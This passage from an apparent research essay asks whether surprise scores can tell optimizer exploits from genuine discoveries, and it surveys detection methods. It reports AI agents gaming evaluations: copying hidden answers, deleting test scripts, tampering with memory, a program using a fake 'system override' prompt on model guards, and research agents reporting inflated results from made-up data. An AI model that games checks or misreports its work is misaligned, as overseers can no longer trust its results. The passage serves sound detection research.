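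Real agents have produced partial versions of the pair. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark task in which agents had to group telecom records that referred to the same entity. One agent worked out the groups from the supplied data. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs earned the same reward, and a submitted file does not show how the agent made it.

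The agents' commands do show it, so a longer record separates these two runs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that an exploit differs from legitimate work in how the agent obtained its reward, and that only the full record can reveal this. Their argument holds for the copied answers but not for the gaits, because separating the gaits requires a fact about the warehouse that no log of the simulation contains, however long it is.

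### Could exploits still score differently on average?

A score does not have to be perfect to be useful. Most exploits and discoveries leave different records, and exploits might tend to get higher surprise scores. How much a score *s* helps depends on its *likelihood ratio*:

LR(*s*) = P(*s* | exploit) / P(*s* | discovery)

Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that a particular result is an exploit:

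odds after seeing the score = odds before × LR(*s*)

If 80% of exploits but only 20% of discoveries exceed some threshold, a score above it has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of an exploit. If exploits and discoveries are equally common among an optimizer's unexpected high scorers, such a score raises the odds of an exploit from even to 4 to 1. That would help, but one in five results above the threshold would still be a discovery, and exceeding the threshold would not show which ones.

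The starting odds matter just as much. If exploits outnumber discoveries 10 to 1, a score above the threshold raises the odds of an exploit to 40 to 1. A score below it has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which lowers the odds to 2.5 to 1, so an exploit is still more likely than a discovery.

Detection experiments have measured a different ratio, because they compare exploits with ordinary honest work. Invented figures show how misleading this could be:

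| Kind of result | Share with a high surprise score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 5% |
| Exploit | 60% |
| Discovery | 60% |

If a high surprise score were 12 times as common among exploits as among ordinary successes, but equally common among exploits and discoveries, it would look like an excellent exploit detector when tested against ordinary successes and yet not help separate exploits from discoveries. This is a realistic worry because a discovery is unexpected by definition.

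The largest comparison so far has the same limitation. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets and had six language models judge 5,021 responses. The best model had an AUROC of 96.2%, which is strong evidence that exploits and honest work usually leave different records. But the models judged whether each response was an exploit, not how surprising it was, and the exploits were compared with "clean" responses rather than verified discoveries.

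Their results also suggest that a likelihood ratio measured in one setting may not hold in another. Four of the strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of multi-turn tool use by agents than on the other datasets. The datasets differ in so many ways that the cause is unclear. Designers may also shift the ratio by fixing the flaws they notice, since the exploits that survive presumably look more normal.

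A discovery can be at least as surprising as an exploit. The physicist Mario Krenn describes an example in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. In 2014 he had an algorithm design quantum-optics experiments from standard laboratory parts. He allowed it two sources of entangled photon pairs, and each pair had three possible joint states. He therefore took 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement to be the absolute limit, but a week later the algorithm had found a way to produce 10.

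This result had a probability of essentially zero under Krenn's expectations, so its surprisal had no upper limit. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realized that the algorithm had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about. The result was correct, and it led to new work connecting quantum optics with graph theory. A rule that treated the most surprising results as exploits would have rejected it.

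### Suspecting the evaluator

A more careful observer would also consider that the evaluator, the program that calculates the score, might be faulty. Suppose that before a run, the observer sees a 5% chance that the optimizer will exploit a fault and a 0.5% chance that it will make a real advance. The score then doubles. The probability of such a jump is 80% if the optimizer exploits a fault, 80% if it makes a real advance, and 0.1% if it does neither.

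| Hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of the jump | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty evaluator | 5% | 0.8 | 89.0% |
| Real advance | 0.5% | 0.8 | 8.9% |
| Neither | 94.5% | 0.001 | 2.1% |

The Bayesian surprise is about 4 bits, and the observer is now almost sure that something unusual has happened. But the odds of a fault against a real advance are still 10 to 1, as they were before the jump, because the jump was equally likely under both hypotheses. The observer is right to suspect a fault only because of the starting beliefs. If we swap the 5% and the 0.5%, the Bayesian surprise is the same, but the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of a real advance.

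The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a similar case in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012). In a telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. By chance she would have got 7,420, give or take 77, so her score has a surprisal of about 460 bits if she was only guessing. Jaynes was still not persuaded that she was telepathic, because several other explanations, including deception, could account for the same data, and he had thought each of them more plausible from the start. He argued that more extreme data would only strengthen his belief in deception.

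The same holds for the optimizer. A more extreme jump is stronger evidence that the cause is either a fault or a real advance. But as long as a real advance predicts the jump just as well as a fault does, belief in a fault can never exceed 10/11, or about 91%.

Evidence that the two hypotheses predict differently could shift the odds, as the dungeon level would for the Oracle. Suppose the engineer reruns the gait in a second simulator, where a real advance would keep its speed 90% of the time and a product of a fault only 5% of the time:

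- If the gait keeps its speed, the odds of a fault become 10 × 0.05/0.90 ≈ 0.56, which favours a real advance by 1.8 to 1.
- If the gait loses its speed, they become 10 × 0.95/0.10 = 95 to 1 in favour of a fault.

But a gait that depended on an incorrect friction value would also keep its speed if the second simulator used the same value, so the rerun couldn't show whether the value was wrong.

Sometimes the result itself favours one hypothesis. If faults produced perfect scores 30% of the time and real advances only 2% of the time, a perfect score would raise the odds of a fault from 10:1 to 150:1. To use this, the observer has to know how evaluators tend to fail. Even a fairly helpful assumption, that only a limited number of states can be corrupt, may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues show that under this assumption, agents that reason about possible corruption can still do almost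 as badly as possible.

A surprise score is easier to interpret when a faulty evaluator is among the explanations considered. Someone watching an optimizer relies on beliefs about what is achievable, which a discovery contradicts, and on the belief that the evaluator works, which an exploit contradicts. A very surprising result therefore suggests that at least one of these beliefs is wrong.

Maguire and colleagues give an example from 2009, when the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. Officials insisted that manipulation was impossible, but a commission investigated. The repeated numbers were a good reason to investigate, but they did not identify the cause, which might have been uneven balls, a defective drum or corrupt officials.

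### Expectations that include the designer's intent

An expectation model can contain anything its builder knows, including what the designer wants. Suppose the engineer with the concrete floor adds that floor's friction, 0.5, to the model. The model then gives the lunging gait a 2% chance of crossing the warehouse, compared with 95% if it uses the rubber floor's friction. The claim that the gait works now has a surprisal of 5.6 bits on concrete and 0.07 bits on rubber.

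The score now separates the exploit from the discovery. This does not contradict the sceptical argument, because the expectation models are no longer the same. The separation comes from the floor's friction rather than the surprisal formula. Without the friction value, both gaits go back to 10 bits. Without the formula, the engineer can still compare the friction of 0.8 that the gait needs with the 0.5 or 0.9 that the floor provides. That comparison also works for a familiar exploit that surprises nobody.

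So separating exploits from discoveries depends on knowing what the designer needs, and the formula expresses the result on a scale. The scale can be useful when that knowledge is incomplete, for instance if the engineer knows only that the friction is probably below 0.6.

This knowledge can be hard to write down. Zheng and colleagues point out that downloading a web page may be legitimate research in one task and cheating in another, where the page leaks the answer. Li and colleagues describe a case from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target performance as quickly as possible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, saw agents freeze parts of the model or stop training the moment it reached the target. METR needed the contest's maintainer to help separate these brittle gains from legitimate optimization.

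### Creativity without value

Boden's definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty and surprise. Dorin and Korb's *Improbable Creativity* (2009) deliberately leaves value out, and its definition is much closer to what a surprise score can measure. The paper defines a *framework* as any procedure that involves chance and generates patterns, such as an artistic style, a random-number generator or biological evolution. Creativity is then introducing and using a framework that is relatively likely to produce patterns that were less likely under earlier frameworks.

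The degree of creativity depends on how unlikely the patterns were before. Suppose the engineers' usual methods would produce the lunging gait once in 10,000 attempts, while the evolutionary search produces it once in 10. The search makes the gait 1,000 times as likely, which is highly creative by this definition, and that ratio is the same whether the real floor is rubber or concrete.

Dorin and Korb argue that value depends on how people receive a work, so Van Gogh and Copernicus did not become more creative when opinion turned in their favour. These examples show that popularity is a poor guide to value, but they don't quite show that creativity can exist without value. An exploit also differs from these examples because it fails its purpose whether or not anyone has noticed.

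Dorin and Korb also reject the requirement that creative work be appropriate to its genre. Ritchie argued that a creative visual artist's work must meet the constraints that distinguish visual art from other things. Dorin and Korb reply that breaking those constraints casts doubt on whether the work is visual art, not on whether it is creative. By the same reasoning, flipping the Lego block could be a creative way to raise a reward without being a way to stack blocks.

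Dorin and Korb suggest adding value back when it is needed, by distinguishing "valued" from "disvalued" creativity. A discovery would be valued creativity and an exploit disvalued creativity. We could then call the NetHack agent's trick a failure without denying that it was ingenious. The value rating would remain a separate judgment.

They add that judging a pattern's creativity also requires knowing how it arose and what the alternatives were. A result that is very improbable under every known framework is some evidence that a new framework produced it. For an optimizer, a high surprise score is evidence that it has found a new method, good or bad.

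### The missing benchmark

Whether exploits and discoveries tend to get different surprise scores is a question for experiment. It requires a collection of verified discoveries and confirmed exploits from the same optimizers, and researchers who calculate the scores without knowing which is which. Several details would matter:

- **Comparable results.** Every result should be unexpected and beat the previous best on the implemented objective, so that the test does not compare exploits with routine work.
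- **Independent labels.** Evidence that the optimizer was not scored on should settle each label, as a trial on the real floor would for the gait.
- **Frozen expectations.** The expectation model must date from before the result, because later models may have learned from it.
- **Complete runs.** The collection should include every qualifying result from a run, not only the ones that make good stories.
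- **A comparison with intent.** The researchers should also test a model that knows the task's purpose, to see how much of any success comes from surprise alone.

The collection would have to be fairly large. With 50 exploits and 50 discoveries, a score that couldn't tell them apart would usually have an AUROC between about 39% and 61%. With 200 of each, the range narrows to 44% to 56%. A result near 50% would mean the sceptics are right in practice as well as in principle. A result of 80% on optimizers that weren't used to choose the score would make surprise a useful first filter.

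No public collection appears to meet this description. The existing ones mostly pair exploits with ordinary work. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains the command-line runs that Belenky and colleagues used, and *EvilGenie* (2025) has human-checked labels for programming solutions. Zheng and colleagues labelled 456 runs from three agent benchmarks and matched many of the exploits with honest runs on the same task. Li and colleagues built HackBench from long records of agents doing machine-learning research, but most of its exploits are artificial, inserted into honest records by a language model.

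| Source | Exploits | What they can be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Selected from eleven datasets | "Clean" responses |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 3,632 runs | 2,352 legitimate runs by the same three models |
| Zheng and colleagues | 314 runs | 142 runs without an exploit |
| Li and colleagues | 169 runs, 128 of them with inserted exploits | Honest commands within the same runs |
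| *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* | Some of its 517 runs | Benign runs |
| *EvilGenie* | Human-checked examples | Legitimate solutions |
| Dharna and colleagues | Some of its 26 anecdotes | Discoveries, from mostly different optimizers |

Only the anecdotes include a substantial number of discoveries, but the editors hand-picked them, knowing the outcomes.

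One of the anecdotes shows that a better collection could come from a single system that produces both discoveries and exploits. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write and revise programs, which an automatic evaluator then scores. The team used it to look for large *cap sets*, sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The sets it found led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of the largest cap sets. FunSearch also produced exploits. Some programs returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones, and FunSearch once located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it so that it was easier to match.

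A full log from a system like FunSearch would contain both exploits and discoveries from the same optimizer, and for problems like cap sets, a separate program could verify the discoveries. Each problem would probably yield very few discoveries, so researchers would need to combine logs from many problems to reach even 50.

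## Which further checks do separate them?

A surprise score can't show whether a result is an exploit when that depends on facts outside the record. Independent checks supply some of those facts from evidence that wasn't used in the optimizer's score. They have separated many exploits from sound results, but each check covers only certain kinds of failure, and several also reject sound results.

### Tests that the optimizer has not seen

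The easiest check is to hold back some of the test cases. *EvilGenie* measured how well this works on coding agents. Its 154 problems come from programming contests, and for each, the agent gets a folder with some test cases and the script that runs them. An agent can cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. The researchers secretly held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They also monitored the test files for changes and had a language model read each final program. When any of these checks flagged a program, a person decided what had happened.

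Three commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, attempted every problem. Fourteen of their programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one:

| What the reviewers found | Programs |
|---|---|
| Exploit | 7 |
| Rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem | 3 |
| Honest program that was too slow | 3 |
| Honest program that missed a special case | 1 |

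Each of the four honest programs had failed just one hidden test. A rule that required two failures would not have flagged them, though it might have missed some exploits.

The hidden tests missed as many exploits as they caught. According to the paper's tables, four other exploits passed every test, including the hidden ones. Another three failed some of the visible tests, so the hidden tests weren't needed to catch them.

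Monitoring the test files did worse. The only alarms came from Gemini CLI, which deleted the test script several times after its program had passed, and edited it once. Its final program was correct in all of these runs. The monitor also missed every program with copied answers, because copying leaves the test files unchanged.

The language model, GPT-5, was the most accurate check. On the 145 problems with sound tests, it raised one false alarm about the programs from Codex and Claude Code and missed no known exploit. On the other nine problems, whose tests were faulty, it made four errors, most of them debatable. But people checked only a sample of the programs that had raised no alarm, so an exploit that passed every check could have gone unnoticed.

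Any flaw in the program that grades hidden tests also affects their results. GenProg, an early system that evolved computer code, once had to sort a list and returned an empty one, which passed because the evaluator checked only that the output was in order. No number of hidden lists would have revealed this, since an empty list is always in order.

The choice of hidden cases matters too. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. In one, they asked for a program that could tile a square grid of any size with as few rectangles as possible, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. The program was optimal on those sizes and inconsistent on others. Hidden tests could have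 revealed this inconsistency only if they included sizes that are not perfect squares.

Sometimes the evaluation already covers every case, so none can be held out for a further check. In another of their experiments, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that solves a logic puzzle by questioning guards, some of whom lie, to find the door that hides $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee the $110 in theory, but the models misunderstood them so often that this strategy won only $83 on average. A later program announced a fake "system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth, and it won $110 every time. The exploit outscored the correct solution even though the evaluation covered all 36 possible arrangements of guards and doors. To expose it, the researchers would have needed a different evaluator, such as guards controlled by a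 simple program that follows the puzzle's rules.

### A lenient evaluator and a strict one

Hu and colleagues studied how exploits spread between agents. To confirm each exploit reliably, they ran every submission through two evaluators. The lenient one used pytest, a standard testing tool, which runs the submitted program and loads any files that come with it. Three known tricks can fool it: the early exit and the configuration file described earlier, and an object that counts as equal to anything.

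The strict evaluator starts the program in a separate process, calls the required function directly and compares its answer with the expected one as text. An early exit produces no answer, the configuration file never loads, and the always-equal object doesn't affect a text comparison.

A submission *s* counts as a confirmed exploit only if it meets three conditions:

*D*(*s*) ≠ ∅, *E*<sub>lenient</sub>(*s*) = 1 and *E*<sub>strict</sub>(*s*) = 0

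*D*(*s*) is the set of known tricks that the code contains, and 1 means that the evaluator passes the submission. The rule requires both a known trick in the code and a disagreement between the evaluators, because either can occur in an honest program. The trick may never run, or the program may be correct without it, and the strict evaluator may reject a program for an unrelated reason. Requiring both makes false accusations rare, but the rule still misses any trick that nobody has listed.

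Strict evaluators reject some correct answers. The checker in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) marked "62°" wrong because the reference answer was "62". *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds test tasks for agents that operate a computer, compared its checking programs with a second evaluation on 450 simple tasks. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checking program was at fault in 76 of them. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of the 76. On a separate set of 120 tasks, the checkers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

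Published benchmarks may be too lenient more often than too strict. *Veritas* (2026) used a language model to search the code of official evaluators for defects. Of the 158 findings that survived review, 91 were defects that made an evaluator too lenient and 29 were defects that made one too strict. One evaluator accepted random numbers in place of survival times. Running a concrete example confirmed 36 of the findings and refuted two, but 31 other attempts were inconclusive.

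Even a check that looks exact can be easy to satisfy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) withdrew a claim that its exact checks proved agents had written genuine numerical simulations. The researchers had found a counterexample that passed every check after they renamed one output without changing the numerical logic. They had avoided this problem in a chip-layout task, where the evaluator recalculated the wiring length from the submitted layout and compared it with the length the agent reported.

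An evaluator that is too strict may be as harmful to a search for discoveries as one that is too lenient, because an unfamiliar but valid solution is especially likely to break an assumption that the evaluator's designer never thought to question.

### Repairing the flaw

When a reviewer suspects a particular flaw, the most direct test is to repair it and score the result again. Suppose earlier methods scored 50 and a new result scores 80. If the new result falls to 55 after the repair while the earlier methods stay at 50, then 25 of the 30 points gained, or 83%, depended on the flaw.

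AlphaEvolve's mathematical results include exploits that disappeared after a repair to the scoring and discoveries that survived a strict evaluator. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36. But Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the scoring.

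The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether there is a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, who worked on the project, describes the first attempt in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*. The evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. After the team changed the score to penalize very short sides, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four. Mathematicians already knew that polygons with three existed.

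Another problem is to find the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor of a given width. An evaluator that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments might miss it cutting through a wall between those moments. The team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional version of the corridor, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

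Rerunning the whole search with the flaw fixed shows whether the optimizer can succeed without it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The drop may overstate the cheating, because the models could also have used the site legitimately.

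Rescoring cannot replace a rerun if the flaw affected training. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* fixed its checker's problem with the degree sign and rescored 57,600 stored responses, of which 237 changed from incorrect to correct. But the faulty checker had also supplied the rewards used to train some of the models, and the new scores could not show what those models would have learned from a sound checker.

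A repair can also exclude discoveries. To avoid rounding errors in a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, although some arrangements can't be drawn that way. A repair also tests only for flaws that someone has thought of.

### From the simulator to the robot

The obvious way to check an optimizer's result from a simulator is to try it in the real world. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux did this with a small four-legged robot in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013). Two numbers controlled its gait, and its score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the floor. The main cause was the simulator's poor model of slipping feet, as in the earlier example of the lunging gait.

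Mouret and colleagues then mapped the possible gaits with 5,500 trials on the robot and another 5,500 in the simulator. Many gaits worked well in both, so the simulator was accurate for some gaits and wrong about others. Their *transferability approach* learns which are which from only about ten real trials:

1. It evolves a population of 40 gaits in the simulator.
2. Every 20 generations, it picks the gait that differs most from the others and runs it on the robot.
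3. It measures how far the real path departed from the simulated one.
4. From these trials it predicts the size of that gap for every other gait, using the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
5. It favours gaits that travel far in the simulator and have a small predicted gap.

The chosen gaits performed similarly in the simulator and on the real robot. They also carried the robot farther than gaits from any other method tested, including one that optimized directly on the robot with 20 trials. But the method that chose them did not find the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 mm. It may miss a good gait that the simulator models badly.

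Novelty is useful in this method for choosing which gaits to test in the few real trials. Each trial then shows whether the simulator modeled that gait accurately.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one solution found in this way walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. It also describes early uses of the approach in humanoid walking and in helping a six-legged robot recover from damage, and uses the approach in its own method. Mouret and colleagues suggest using the same idea wherever a less demanding test stands in for a more demanding one. For example, a few trials in many environments could show which controllers will work outside the handful of environments used for training.

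A real trial still tests only what someone measures. The tokamak controller held the plasma stable in a real reactor, but the measure of success left out the strain on the machine.

### Right answer, wrong mechanism

A result can be correct and still mislead people if its explanation is wrong. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, had AI agents find out whether the arrival times of light at a simulated detector embedded in ice could distinguish muons from electrons. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent's result held up on its own data but its explanation did not.

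Three of these agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They had calculated the share of each event's light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of the event. When the particles passed 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. Muons actually produce the sharper burst, with an average of 37% of their light arriving within the first nanosecond, compared with 17% for electrons. The agents' measure separated the two particles because electron events contained about eight times as much light, including a little that arrived late and made the events last longer. At 25 metres, where the amounts of light were similar, the share averaged 0.51 for both.

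Eulig proposes a *regime-shift check* for such cases. The reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict what will happen in a setting that the agent did not use to support it, then tests the prediction there. In the lunging gait example, an engineer might believe that the gait is fast simply because of its long stride. If so, it should stay fast when the simulated friction falls from 0.9 to 0.7. But the gait needs friction of at least 0.8, so it would slip, and the engineer would learn before anyone built the robot that the gait's speed depends on friction.

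This check flagged four of the seven faulty explanations. Catching the other three required recalculating the data with the correct measure, which a reviewer of a new discovery wouldn't know. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so we can't treat seven out of seven as a detection rate. A wrong explanation can also pass the check if it happens to predict correctly in every setting that anyone tries.

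In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should actively search for ways a claim could fail. They gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression. It found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (*p* = 0.0006). The other had to find no relationship, and its estimate was close to zero (*p* = 0.855).

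Fa and Culjak describe these conclusions as conflicting, which is a little too strong. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. The experiment still shows how easily an agent can reach the conclusion it was asked for, and it supports Fa and Culjak's argument that new experiments are worth more than further analysis of the same data.

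### What the logs reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method could be expected to score at most about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy above this ceiling in five of 20 runs, and reported 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

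Comparing scores with a known ceiling is an excellent way to catch exploits, but it misses those that score below the ceiling. One Agent Laboratory run also used made-up data and scored 66%, under its ceiling of 70%. Luo and colleagues found this by reading the code.

They then tested how much such records help in general. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 cases, half of which had the fault. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each case for the fault twice, first with only the paper and then with the paper, logs and code.

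| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as a coin toss. With the logs and code, it caught 78.3% of the faulty cases but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% of the projects the model flagged would actually be faulty.

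Real faults may also be harder to find than the ones tested. The two systems rarely trained on test data or misused metrics, so the researchers inserted those faults by hand. When they changed the code to train on test data, they also edited the logs to match, which guaranteed that the logs contained evidence of the fault.

Outsiders often have no logs to read. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

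### What a proof settles

Mathematics offers the strongest check. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and established results, regardless of a persuasive style or a lucky choice of test cases. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it.

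A proof can establish that a construction works beyond the cases used to score it, as AlphaEvolve's work on Kakeya sets shows. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve was scored on only a selection of these spaces, each based on a different prime, so a good score didn't establish that a construction would work for other primes. For a construction in three dimensions, Google's Deep Think wrote an informal proof, which AlphaProof turned into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the argument was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

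Neither kind of checking shows that a result is new. Tao recalls that the team first thought the four-dimensional construction clearly improved on the best known one. They later found that Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same construction.

A proof assistant also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The check establishes that the theorem is true, but people still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it defines the fluid, the force and the infinite speeds as the prize problem does.

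They also have to decide whether the theorem answers their own question. Someone who wants to know what a fluid can do without any outside force needs a different theorem.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Formal statements need the same care. A proof assistant could correctly certify that a program always returns a sorted list, even if that list is always empty. A person has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the original items.

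## Is flagging unusual results still useful to a human reviewer?

Dharna and colleagues suggest that researchers filter surprising outputs to find credible candidates for experiments. A surprise score can't separate exploits from discoveries, but it can help with this filtering. Careful checks take time, and reviewers can use the score to choose which results to look at first.

### A queue of 282 results

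Suppose an optimizer completes 10,000 runs, of which 100 are exploits, 5 are discoveries and the rest are ordinary. A flag based on surprise picks out 80% of the exploits, 80% of the discoveries and 2% of the ordinary results. An independent check then rejects 90% of the exploits it sees and 10% of everything else. On average, this gives:

| | Exploits | Discoveries | Ordinary results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
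| All runs | 100 | 5 | 9,895 | 10,000 |
| Random sample of the same size as the queue | 2.8 | 0.14 | 279 | 282 |
| Flagged | 80 | 4 | 198 | 282 |
| Flagged, then passed by the check | 8 | 3.6 | 178 | 190 |

Inspecting flagged results turns up about 28 times as many of both exploits and discoveries as inspecting the same number of randomly sampled results. This cuts the number of results a reviewer reads per discovery from about 2,000 to about 70. But the queue still contains 20 exploits for every discovery, the same ratio as in the full set of runs. The check lowers that ratio to about 2.2 to 1.

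The check keeps most of the ordinary results because nothing is wrong with them. The reviewer needs another way to remove them, such as dropping results that don't beat the previous best. If that removed all 178, nearly a third of the remaining results would be discoveries.

The 2% figure may be optimistic. When Quan and colleagues tested language models as exploit detectors, the models wrongly flagged 2.2% to 35.3% of clean responses at the same threshold. At the highest of those rates, a surprise flag would put about 3,500 ordinary results in the queue.

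The ratio of 20 to 1 is also invented, though a real review queue in mathematics had a similar one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent's built-in verifier narrowed its answers to 212 candidates. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27, which experts then examined closely.

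Of the 200 candidates that the team could clearly mark right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 were already in the literature, which left five that seemed new. The other 50 resemble exploits because they satisfied a flawed or misread problem statement but missed its purpose. There were ten of these for each solution that seemed new. The slowest step was checking whether an answer addressed the intended problem and whether it was already known, and during that step the count of new solutions fell from nine to five.

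### Curious agents that hunt for bugs

Game studios have tried a similar division of labour, in which agents that seek novelty search a game for bugs and people sort what they find. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, released 320 agents into a map 500 metres square, full of walls to climb and gaps to jump. An agent's reward for reaching a place depended on how often agents had been there before:

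reward = 0.5 × (1 − *N*/500)

*N* is the number of visits, and a place counted as new if it was more than five metres from every earlier one. The agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas.

The agents explored by seeking novelty, but the designers chose which paths to save. They drew boundaries that players should not cross, and the system recorded a path only if it crossed one at a new point. The recorded paths revealed a gap that the researchers had deliberately left in a wall. They also revealed a bug the researchers had not planted, in which agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

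*CCPT* (2022) shows that flagging can work much better when the system has information about the designers' intentions. Its agents learned from both curiosity and human demonstrations of the intended route to a goal. After training, the program highlighted paths that reached the goal with an average curiosity score above a threshold, because such paths had strayed far from the demonstrations. Agents trained on curiosity alone explored the most territory and came across ten bugs, but the program highlighted only three of them. Agents trained on both found 13 bugs, and the program highlighted them all. The test was small and used planted bugs, and the method can miss bugs far from the demonstrated route. It would presumably also highlight a clever shortcut that the designers liked.

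The most relevant recent case comes from Electronic Arts, where testers look for unfair ways to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) first trained a scoring agent 20 times with ordinary reinforcement learning. Each time, the agent settled on one of the same two shots.

Their own method, RAID, trains agents one after another and withholds the reward for goals that resemble an earlier agent's. A goal counts as different if it uses another type of shot or is taken more than two metres from where the earlier agent shot. Ten rounds took 14 hours and 30 rounds took 48. Of the 30 rounds, 19 produced a strategy that scored on at least 10% of attempts, but only three of those came from the last 11 rounds.

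When Fuchs and colleagues showed RAID's first results to the hockey game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. A high-scoring strategy could also be legitimate play, and they acknowledge that people still have to tell the two apart. Testers can give RAID a list of legitimate strategies at the start so that it doesn't keep returning them, which is a simple way to update what it treats as expected.

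Other systems also judge the results automatically. Wuji, a 2019 system described in the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), explores with evolution and reinforcement learning, but uses four rules drawn from 1,349 real bugs to decide what counts as a bug. It found three new bugs that developers confirmed.

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) compared Wuji with TITAN, a tester built on a language model, in two commercial online games. The paper reports that TITAN detected 82% of known bugs, Wuji 45.5% and professional testers 18%. These percentages are rough because they seem to represent 9, 5 and 2 bugs out of only 11 in one of the games. The professionals were also focused on finishing their tasks. One quest required six kills but sometimes ended after five, and people who killed all six saw nothing wrong. TITAN's false alarm rate was 30%.

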